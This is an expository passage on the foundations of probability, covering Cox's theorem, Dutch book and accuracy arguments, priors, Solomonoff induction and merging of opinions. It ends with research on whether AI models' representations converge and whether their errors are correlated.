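Multiplication has this property. Cox showed that any sufficiently smooth function that has it for all numbers is multiplication on some scale.

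The computer scientist Joseph Halpern described a gap here in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999). The two routes have to agree only for combinations of numbers that occur among the robot's plausibilities. A robot with finitely many statements has finitely many such combinations, and the equation can fail for all others. Halpern constructed a system with 12 possible cases whose plausibilities are probabilities, except for a few that he shifted by a tiny amount δ. In this system, F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 and F(3/11, 11/19) is 3/19. Cox's equation would make them equal, because they are the two ways of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. But no three statements in the system have those plausibilities in sequence, so the two results can differ. No rescaling turns the system's plausibilities into probabilities, even though it meets Cox's assumptions.

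Mathematicians have repaired Cox's theorem by adding assumptions. Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof that requires the plausibilities to come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which is possible only with infinitely many statements. Terenin and Draper point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) that a proof like this doesn't cover a roll of two dice. They instead require the rules to remain consistent if the same event is repeated. Paris's assumption excludes even a coin toss, so *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) describes work in progress on a similar idea. Halpern discusses another repair in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, which is to add irrelevant statements about imaginary coin tosses until there are enough statements for the proof. He objects that this requires opinions about events nobody was interested in.

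That seems easy to accept for a system that people can ask about anything, including coin tosses. The first desideratum, that plausibility is a single number, is harder to defend. It implies that any two statements can be ranked against each other, however unrelated they are, and it can make having no evidence look the same as having balanced evidence. Jaynes says that the robot's physical brain practically forces us to use real numbers, but a computer can store several numbers for each statement, as in the four-part scheme of Klein and colleagues. Cox's theorem therefore supports the probability rules for a reasoner that uses one number per statement, but it doesn't show that one number is enough.

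### A bet that always loses

The next argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who linked credences to betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

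According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting prices that break the probability rules always allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the rules never allow such a set, given suitable limits on the bets. The converse is essential because there would be little point in obeying the rules if everyone faced a sure loss anyway.

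The weak premise is the link between credences and bets. The person with the two credences of 0.6 can refuse to bet. She might even profit by selling both tickets for a total of $1.20 and paying out $1, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". So the problem with her credences can't be that they will lose her money. Ramsey and de Finetti thought her credences were inconsistent, and the bets show this because she values the two tickets at $1.20 when together they are worth exactly $1.

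The rules of probability are harder to follow in mathematics, because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has recognized. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in one of these truths is open to bets that guarantee a loss. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that 0.5 can be more reasonable than certainty for someone who has no idea whether the statement is a logical truth. A reasoner with limited time therefore cannot fully obey the rules without sometimes being more confident than its evidence warrants.

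### The argument from accuracy

Another argument replaces money with closeness to the truth. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950. For each statement, take the difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and square it. Lower scores are better. If it rains, the sums for the two statements about tomorrow are:

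Credences 0.6 and 0.6: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

Credences 0.5 and 0.5: (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50

If it stays dry, the two terms in each sum swap places and the totals are the same. The person could therefore have known without looking at the sky that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem that, for any credences that break the probability rules, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case. If credences obey the rules, no alternative is more accurate in every possible case. This argument applies even to people who refuse to bet.

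The argument's weak premise is its choice of score. Without the squaring, both pairs of credences would have a total of 1.0 and neither would be better. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that even changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 makes the general proof fail. The result still holds for rain or no rain after such a change, but it may not hold when there are three outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will bring exactly one of sun, rain and snow, and the score uses cubes instead of squares. Credences of 1/3 in each score 0.370 whatever happens. Credences of 0.4 in each add up to 1.2 and so break the rules of probability, but they score 0.344, which is better. With squares, the credences of 1/3 score better, at 0.667 against 0.680.

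Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to reject cubes. They usually say that a good score should be "strictly proper", meaning that anyone whose credences obey the rules expects those credences to score better than any others. Brier wanted this because forecasters were shading their forecasts to improve their ratings. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports certainty. Under the unsquared score, she expects 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

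Norton replies that this requirement assumes what the argument was meant to prove, because it protects only credences that already obey the rules. A person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would calculate that reporting 0.5 and 0.5 would earn her the best Brier score, so she would have a reason to misreport what she believes. He is right that accuracy alone doesn't single out probabilities. But dropping the requirement has strange results too. Someone who knew that a lottery machine picked sun, rain or snow with equal chances would expect a better cubic score if she raised all three credences from 1/3 to 0.4. Most people would rather give up the cubic score than do this, but that choice relies on a conviction about chances as well as a wish to be accurate.

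None of the three arguments can convince someone who rejects its weak premise. But the premises differ, so a critic has to reject all three to avoid accepting the rules.

### How evidence changes a credence

The rule for combining two statements with "and" leads directly to Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It gives the credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E:

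P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

In a numerical version of Jaynes's rain example, it never rains by 10 o'clock without clouds first, and clouds also appear on a quarter of the mornings that stay dry. A robot starts with a credence of 0.2 that it will rain by 10, then sees clouds at 9:45. The probability of clouds is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4, so the robot's credence in rain rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

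Suppose that another robot started with a credence of 0.05 in rain and agrees about how clouds and rain are related. For this robot, the probability of clouds is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2875, and its new credence in rain is 0.05 / 0.2875, or about 0.17. The clouds made both robots more confident of rain, and neither broke a rule, but the first now thinks rain as likely as not and the second thinks it unlikely.

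The starting values of 0.2 and 0.05 are priors, the credences a reasoner has before seeing a given piece of evidence. A prior can come from earlier evidence, such as past weather records, but the robot needed a prior to interpret those records too. The robot's earliest prior therefore did not come from evidence.

### The cube factory

An obvious way to choose that first prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace relied on this principle, and John Maynard Keynes named it. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors but fails in other cases, and the standard counterexample is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989).

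In the version that Wolfgang Schwarz uses in *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres, and nothing else is known about it. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre? Indifference between the possible lengths gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most 1 also has a face area of at most 1 and a volume of at most 1, and we could be indifferent between areas or volumes instead:

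| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Range for these cubes | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, in cm | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Face area, in cm² | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Volume, in cm³ | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same event, and the robot has the same information in each. Each answer also comes from credences that obey the probability rules. But spreading credence evenly over one quantity spreads it unevenly over the others. A robot that is indifferent between lengths gives half of its credence to the smallest eighth of the possible volumes, which is a definite opinion about volume. An even spread therefore isn't a neutral starting point until someone specifies which quantity it is even over.

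This is a problem for Jaynes's last desideratum. Three robots could know exactly the same things about the factory and still disagree, because "assign the same plausibilities when you know the same" doesn't determine which plausibilities to assign.

### Maximum entropy and symmetry

People who accept the probability rules and Bayes's rule are called Bayesians. Subjective Bayesians think a reasoner is free to choose any prior that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians think that what the reasoner knows, or doesn't know, narrows the choice much further. Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian, had two main methods for finding the right prior.

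One method is to choose the credences with maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of credences is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

With no other information, entropy is highest when every alternative has the same credence, which is also what indifference recommends. The method can also use partial information. In an example based on one of van Fraassen's, a robot knows that a loaded die landed on 2, 4 or 6, and that the die's even results average 3. Low numbers must then be more common, but the credence in a 2 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. Maximizing entropy spreads the credences as evenly as the information allows: about 0.62 for a 2, 0.27 for a 4 and 0.12 for a 6.

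But the result depends on how one divides up the alternatives. For a six-sided die, maximum entropy gives an odd number a credence of 1/2, but if the alternatives are listed as "odd, 2, 4, 6", the credence falls to 1/4. A die divides obviously into faces, whereas in the factory example there is no obvious choice between dividing by length, area or volume. Jaynes recognized this problem, and for continuous quantities he measured entropy relative to a prior that he chose by other means.

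Those other means were symmetries, which are changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. He required the credences to be the same before and after such a change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the factory measures in centimetres or inches. Changing the unit should then not change the form of its credences, so every doubling in size gets equal credence. If the sides range from 1/2 to 2, they span two doublings, one of them below 1, so the probability of a side below 1 is 1/2. The areas range from 1/4 to 4, with two of four doublings below 1, and the volumes from 1/8 to 8, with three of six. The answer is 1/2 each time, so the paradox disappears.

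The problem returns if the sides can be arbitrarily small, as in the original factory. There are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 1 centimetre, and equal probabilities for all of them cannot add up to 1. One could assume a smallest side, but the answer would depend on which one, and the robot was told nothing that would settle the choice. With a smallest side of 1/1024 of a centimetre, for example, 10 of the 11 doublings lie below 1 centimetre, so the answer is 10/11.

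Even when symmetry applies, it can allow more than one answer. Van Fraassen imagines a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost and thinks it equally likely that she is in friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory. Red territory has a headquarters area and another area, which also seem equally likely to her. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Most people say that this shouldn't change her credence of 0.5 that she is in Blue territory. Maximum entropy, extended to cases like this, raises it to about 0.53. Van Fraassen reports three different rules that seem to satisfy the symmetry requirements equally well.

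Physics gives a reason to doubt that pure thought could settle such choices. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states, and we want the chance that they share a state. We can treat every arrangement as equally likely, but the answer depends on how we count arrangements. If we count them as we would for two labelled balls in two boxes, there are four, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the chance is 1/2. If swapping the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement, there are three, and the chance is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the chance is 0. The second way of counting is correct for photons and the third for electrons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could have known this without evidence.

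Other objective Bayesians favour simple hypotheses, such as those that a short computer program can express. Critics of all these methods reply that a reasoner who knows nothing should not have a precise credence. In the factory example, its credence might be the whole range from 1/8 to 1/2. A range reflects the reasoner's ignorance better, but it drops Cox's assumption that a credence is a single number, and someone still has to choose which priors belong in the range.

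### One rational credence or several

The disagreement about priors is part of a wider one about rationality. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a given question. Permissivists hold that two people can sometimes respond differently to the same evidence without either being irrational.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. If she took a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random, her belief would be as rational as one she had reached by studying the evidence. White finds this absurd, because studying the evidence should lead to the truth more reliably than chance does.

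Miriam Schoenfield answered in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by different standards, for instance in how much simplicity counts in favour of a theory. The juror regards her own standards as more reliable than others. The pill might give her a belief that her standards count against, so from her point of view taking it is worse than weighing the evidence herself. This explains why permissivists needn't be indifferent between their own opinion and somebody else's, but a neutral observer can't use it to decide which opinion to trust.

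Thomas Kelly pointed out that it matters whether the thesis is about credences or plain beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with numbers. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.65 in a statement, and everybody has that credence. Each person must still decide whether to believe the statement outright or suspend judgement, and suspending judgement is worth 0. One person values a true belief at 2 and a false one at −3. Believing is worth 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25 to her on average, so she believes the statement. Another person values them at 1 and −2. Believing is worth 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05 to him on average, so he suspends judgement. They agree about the evidence and differ only in the values they give to true and false beliefs.

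Two AI systems could both have a credence of 0.65 that a town received its charter in 1248, yet one might answer "1248" and the other "I don't know" because their developers set different penalties for error. Even if there were a single correct credence, any machine's decision to state a belief would still involve values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, takes a position between the two camps in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008). He agrees with subjective Bayesians that a probability is a state of partial information in some mind, and that no mind can calculate one without a prior. But he denies that this makes probability a matter of choice, because becoming more confident of winning a lottery doesn't improve anyone's odds. A calculator adds 2 + 3 by an internal process, but the sum is about numbers, not the calculator. Likewise, someone estimating the chance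 that a ticket will win is thinking about lottery balls, even though the thinking happens in a brain.

Yudkowsky then imagines a man whose prior gives his lottery ticket a 90% chance of winning, although a hundred million tickets have been sold. His calculations may be flawless, and he would reject a prior of one in a hundred million as firmly as we reject his. Nobody can judge between the two priors without relying on a prior of their own. Yudkowsky thinks we should still say the man is wrong, because by the priors we have, he will almost certainly lose.

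This seems a good account of why probabilities feel objective to the person who holds them. It also shows that credences can be free from wishes, because wanting to win plays no part in the calculation. But on this account, people with the same evidence need not agree. Yudkowsky accepts that some priors are better than ours, because they give more probability to what actually happens, and that we can't tell in advance which ones. This hardly matters for the lottery, since almost everybody shares the relevant background. It matters more for the cube factory, where each of the three robots could say about its own answer exactly what Yudkowsky says about his.

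### Why good calibration is not enough

Perhaps we can use experience to choose between reasoners when we can't do so by argument. A common test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should turn out true. But forecasters can all pass this test and still disagree about every case.

Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says "30%" every day. Another studies the barometer and says "90%" on 50 of the days and "10%" on the other 150. It rains on 45 of the 50 and 15 of the 150. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since each probability they give matches the fraction of those days on which it rains. But their forecasts differ every day, and anyone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors would much prefer the second forecaster's.

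The Brier score does distinguish them. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09, averaged over the 200 days and counting only the probability given to rain. Norton recounts that Brier knew his score would lead forecasters with no skill to state the usual frequency for the season. That forecast is the best they can do and is well calibrated, but it contains no information about any particular day.

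A machine can be perfectly calibrated without any information about the subject. Suppose a list of statements includes the negation of each one. Exactly half of the list is true, so a machine that gives every statement a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on it. Calibration is also a property of many credences taken together, so we cannot use it to tell which of two credences is better for a question that arises only once, such as whether a particular conjecture is true.

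If the first forecaster has also seen the barometer and ignores it, he violates Jaynes's requirement to use all the relevant evidence, and his perfect calibration does not reveal this. If he has no barometer, his 30% may be reasonable, and the two forecasters differ only because they have different evidence.

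## Whether more evidence makes different reasoners agree

Two reasoners with different priors may still end up agreeing once they have seen enough. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, which neither of them knows. The first starts out thinking every rate of heads equally likely, and the second is nearly convinced that heads are rare. Statisticians call these priors Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,99). The two numbers work like imaginary earlier tosses: one head and one tail for the first reasoner, one head and 99 tails for the second. Each reasoner's credence that the next toss will be heads is then:

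(imaginary heads + real heads) / (imaginary tosses + real tosses)

If exactly 70% of the real tosses land heads, the credences are:

| Real tosses | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.355 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.637 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.693 |

After 10 tosses the two would accept completely different bets. After 10,000 they differ by less than a percentage point.

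A third reasoner considers only two possibilities, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time, and gives each a credence of 0.5. His prior for the true rate is zero, and it stays zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes's rule updates a prior by multiplying it. Seven heads in 10 tosses are about twice as probable with a fair coin as with the biased one, so his credence that the coin is fair rises to 0.67. After 10,000 tosses he is practically certain that it is fair, so the additional evidence has made him more confident of something false.

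### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when such differences disappear. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, states it for two reasoners who watch the same endless sequence of observations. Call their credences p and q, and let Eₙ be the first n observations. The main condition, known as absolute continuity, is that q rules out nothing that p allows:

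if p(A) > 0, then q(A) > 0, for every event A

Both reasoners must also give some probability to every finite run of observations. Then, with a probability of 1 according to p:

the largest gap |p(A given Eₙ) − q(A given Eₙ)|, over all events A, shrinks to 0 as n grows

This result is strong because it covers events about the whole future, not just the next toss. The two reasoners with Beta priors meet the condition in both directions, so each is certain they will come to agree.

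But the theorem doesn't guarantee how soon reasoners will agree, or that what they agree on is true. Suppose a fourth reasoner considers the same two possibilities as the third but starts with a credence of only 0.01 that the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, the evidence has overwhelmed that prior too, and both reasoners are wrongly sure that the coin is fair.

### Agreement between people with different evidence

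Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

For example, a friend secretly rolls a fair die and gets a 2. She tells Alice whether the number is in the lower half (1 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 6), and she tells Bob whether it is at most 4. Alice and Bob each know what kind of hint the other received. The friend asks them how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4. Alice says 1/3 and Bob says 1/2. Alice thinks about Bob's answer and says 1/3 again. Bob now reasons that if her hint had been "upper half", his answer would have told her that the number was 4, and she would have said 1. So her hint was "lower half", and he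 changes his answer to 1/3, which means they now agree without telling each other their hints.

Bob needed to know that Alice had the same prior, made no mistakes and had received one of two possible hints. The shared prior is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. The three robots that disagreed about the cube factory don't share a prior, so they could keep telling each other their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 without ever agreeing.

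### A prior that leaves nothing out

If a prior of zero is what prevents learning, one remedy is to give every possibility at least a little credence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this for every pattern a computer could produce. The reasoner writes its observations as a string of zeros and ones and predicts the next bit, as follows:

1. Choose a reference machine, which is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program.
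2. Imagine feeding it random bits, as if from tossing a fair coin. A particular program n bits long then turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a 10-bit program this is 1/1,024, and for a 20-bit program it is about one in a million.
3. The prior for a string x, written λ(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. To find it, add up 2⁻ⁿ for all the programs that produce such an output, leaving out copies with useless extra bits at the end.
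4. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is λ(x followed by 1) / λ(x).

Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities can sum to less than 1, and mathematicians usually rescale them. Short programs get the most weight, though long ones still get some. This makes the weighting a precise version of the advice to prefer simple hypotheses.

Neth tests the idea on a string of ten zeros. One program that fits the string prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones. In an ordinary programming language, the first is shorter. If the first is 5 bits long, the second is 9, and we ignore all other programs, their weights are 1/32 and 1/512. The probability that the next bit is a zero is then 16/17, or about 0.94.

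But program length depends on the machine. Suppose, adapting a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, that a programming language has the basic symbols A and B instead of 0 and 1. A prints a 0 in the first ten places and a 1 in every later place, and B does the reverse. "Print A forever" now gives ten zeros followed by ones. To get nothing but zeros, a programmer has to write "print A ten times, then print B forever". If the two programs swap lengths, the probability of another zero falls to 1/17, about 0.06, and the machine predicts a one. This language seems strange to us because its symbols change their meaning after the tenth place, but someone brought up on A and B could say the same of our 0 and 1.

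### Why the choice of machine might not matter

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply with the invariance theorem. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, and the same translator works for all of them. So for any two machines U and V there is a constant c such that:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x

Here K is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Each machine's prior therefore gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it. Neither prior rules out anything the other allows, so the merging theorem applies. If the zeros continue, the machine that uses A and B will make some wrong predictions and then come to predict more zeros.

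However, the constant can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines tossing a coin a million times and recording the results as a string. On an ordinary machine, the prior for that string is about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then designs a second machine that prints the string if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. The second machine can still run every program, but its prior for the string is above 1/2, so a reasoner who used it would start out expecting that one arbitrary sequence.

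So the invariance theorem implies that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, but it guarantees little for any particular number of observations. People and AI systems have to make decisions after finitely many observations, when the choice does matter.

### Neth's dilemma

A second problem with Solomonoff's prior is that no program can calculate it. Doing so would require a general method for finding the shortest program for any given string, and none exists. Defenders answer that a computer can approximate the prior, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time. Neth argues that this answer undermines their earlier answer about convergence.

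The reason comes from a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, he showed how to build a sequence that defeats it. The sequence starts with a 0. Each later bit is a 1 if the prior's probability of a 1, given the bits so far, is below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence because a program can calculate the prior. Since the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half with each step, and its probability for the whole infinite sequence is zero.

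The simplest case is a reasoner who treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Her probability for a 1 is always exactly 1/2, so the construction produces only zeros. She never learns this pattern, even after seeing a billion zeros.

Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations to Solomonoff's prior may rule out different ones, in which case the merging theorem no longer covers them. Neth draws on a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who showed that a reasoner in this position must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two of them towards maximal disagreement. Suppose another reasoner has credence 0.5 in "all zeros" and 0.5 in fair tosses. After ten zeros, his credence in "all zeros" is 1,024/1,025, while the first reasoner's is still 0. Before seeing any bits, he thought there was an even chance that they would end up this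 far apart.

One could accept only those computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior that rule out the same sequences. But there would then be some computable pattern that they all miss, and Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it missed none. One could instead treat the uncomputable prior as one's real opinion and the approximations as tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical system could have such an opinion, since it can only represent and act on what it can compute.

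By this argument, more evidence isn't guaranteed to make reasoners agree, but they still might. Two working systems might both leave open every pattern that matters in practice, as the two reasoners with Beta priors do for coins. They would then come to agree because of what they both assumed at the start. Neth notes that this won't trouble subjective Bayesians, who never expected evidence alone to produce agreement.

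### Reasoners who choose their own evidence

The reasoners so far have passively received the same observations, but a reasoner that acts also affects what it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI uses a prior like Solomonoff's to predict its surroundings and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

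"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable rule of behaviour. The machine assigns a high prior to a world that looks normal while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. While the agent obeys, this world and a normal one produce the same observations, so the agent never becomes less confident that it is in the world that punishes disobedience. In one version, its credence stays at about 0.99. The agent then expects a value of less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from following the rule.

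For example, suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI still follows the rule, even though random guessing would get half the bits right. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because no later punishment can deter it. With another unlucky choice of machine, an agent with a finite lifetime rates all ways of behaving as equally good.

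Prediction without action still works on any reference machine, within the limits of the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can hold for agents. Two agents with different forbidden actions could disagree forever, because neither would perform the experiment that could change its mind. Forcing an agent to explore more would help, but one known method makes it try actions it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

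### The search for a natural machine

These problems would shrink if one reference machine were the right one. Müller tried to find out whether one is by comparing how easily machines can imitate each other. His rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He therefore imagined a random walk among machines, in which each machine reads random bits that make it start imitating another. The walk should rarely visit unnatural machines because they are hard to imitate, so the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

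Müller proved that these shares don't exist for the set of all machines. The walk can enter and never leave an endless chain of machines in which each is very likely to imitate a slightly altered copy of itself, much like a computer virus. He also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Renaming all the output strings turns any set of machines into another that is equally justified, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original names. The language of A and B is one such renaming.

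Another proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the standard machine.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the physical universe to define complexity. The complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it. This still leaves a choice of measure, because Özkural also offers six alternatives based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), and a small device may use a lot of energy. Nobody yet has a complete description of how the universe computes at the lowest level, either. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought that solving any hard problem requires some subjectivity, in the form of what the reasoner already knows.

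### Whether learning needs assumptions

Under David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, every learning method does equally well when its results are averaged evenly over all the ways the unseen data could turn out. Suppose that one method predicts that the third bit of a three-bit string will repeat the second, and another predicts that it will differ. Each method is right about four of the eight possible strings, so on this average a method that learns from experience does no better than one that does the opposite.

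Giving all strings equal weight in the average is itself a strong assumption. It amounts to treating every bit as a fair coin toss, as the reasoner who learned nothing from a billion zeros did. Anyone who thinks the world has any regularity should reject that average, though the theorem doesn't establish which regularities to expect.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald replied in 2021 to the conclusion that no learning method is more justified than any other. That conclusion treats a method as taking in only data, so any assumptions have to be built into it. Many standard methods also need a set of hypotheses, which the user supplies for each problem. We can then justify the method relative to that set, because with enough data the method will do almost as well as the best hypothesis in the set, a guarantee that some methods lack. The third coin reasoner got this guarantee when he settled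 on whichever of his two hypotheses fitted the tosses better, although neither was true.

### Whether the insides of AI models are growing alike

Language models don't calculate Solomonoff's prior, but researchers have checked whether models trained by different companies on overlapping text end up alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

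*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind this and repeats it on a larger scale. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly to the image, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the caption. They then counted how many of those ten images had their captions on the other list. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

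In the repeat, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pairs, compared with about 1% expected by chance, but only 0.8% with 15 million pairs. A small collection has few close matches, so two models can pick the same item simply because nothing closer is available. In a large collection, the vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed steady across collection sizes. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests also no longer come with greater overlap.

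Whether models appear to converge depends on how similarity is measured. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for chance similarity in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but the overlap between near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining overlap is the same agreement about broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the dependence on the measure as unavoidable and describes what two models share by listing the similarity tests they pass.

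Models resemble each other much more when they learned from the same kind of data. Six language models ranked the similarity of captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement could equally come from learning the structure of the world or how people write about it. The weaker match between text and images is better evidence that models learn the structure of the world, although images also reflect people's choices about what to photograph and put online.

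Two models may represent a question similarly but answer it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that similarity between the models was 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two models that give the same correct answer may agree just because it is correct. Shared mistakes need another explanation, so they are a better test of independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set of 71 models, the pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company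 shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Later studies had similar results. In a legal test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

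Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. They made ten judges by prompting each of five small open models in two ways, and these judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors). The average correlation was 0.56 for three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from one company. Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause.

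Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations, though 17 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

Errors in the official answers explain some of this correlation, because good models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the official answers at random, the correlation among the ten judges made from open models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Faulty answers would matter more for the three leading models, because they make few errors of their own.

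With forecasts, errors can be highly correlated even when every forecaster is as good as possible. If two people correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of the models' correlation therefore comes from chance errors that no forecaster could have avoided.

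By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared the size of each model's deviation on each of 62 tasks. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, although other models' results were closely related. Comparing the size of deviations doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If advisers err independently and each is right with the same probability, above 1/2, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. When each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 is right 92% of the time.

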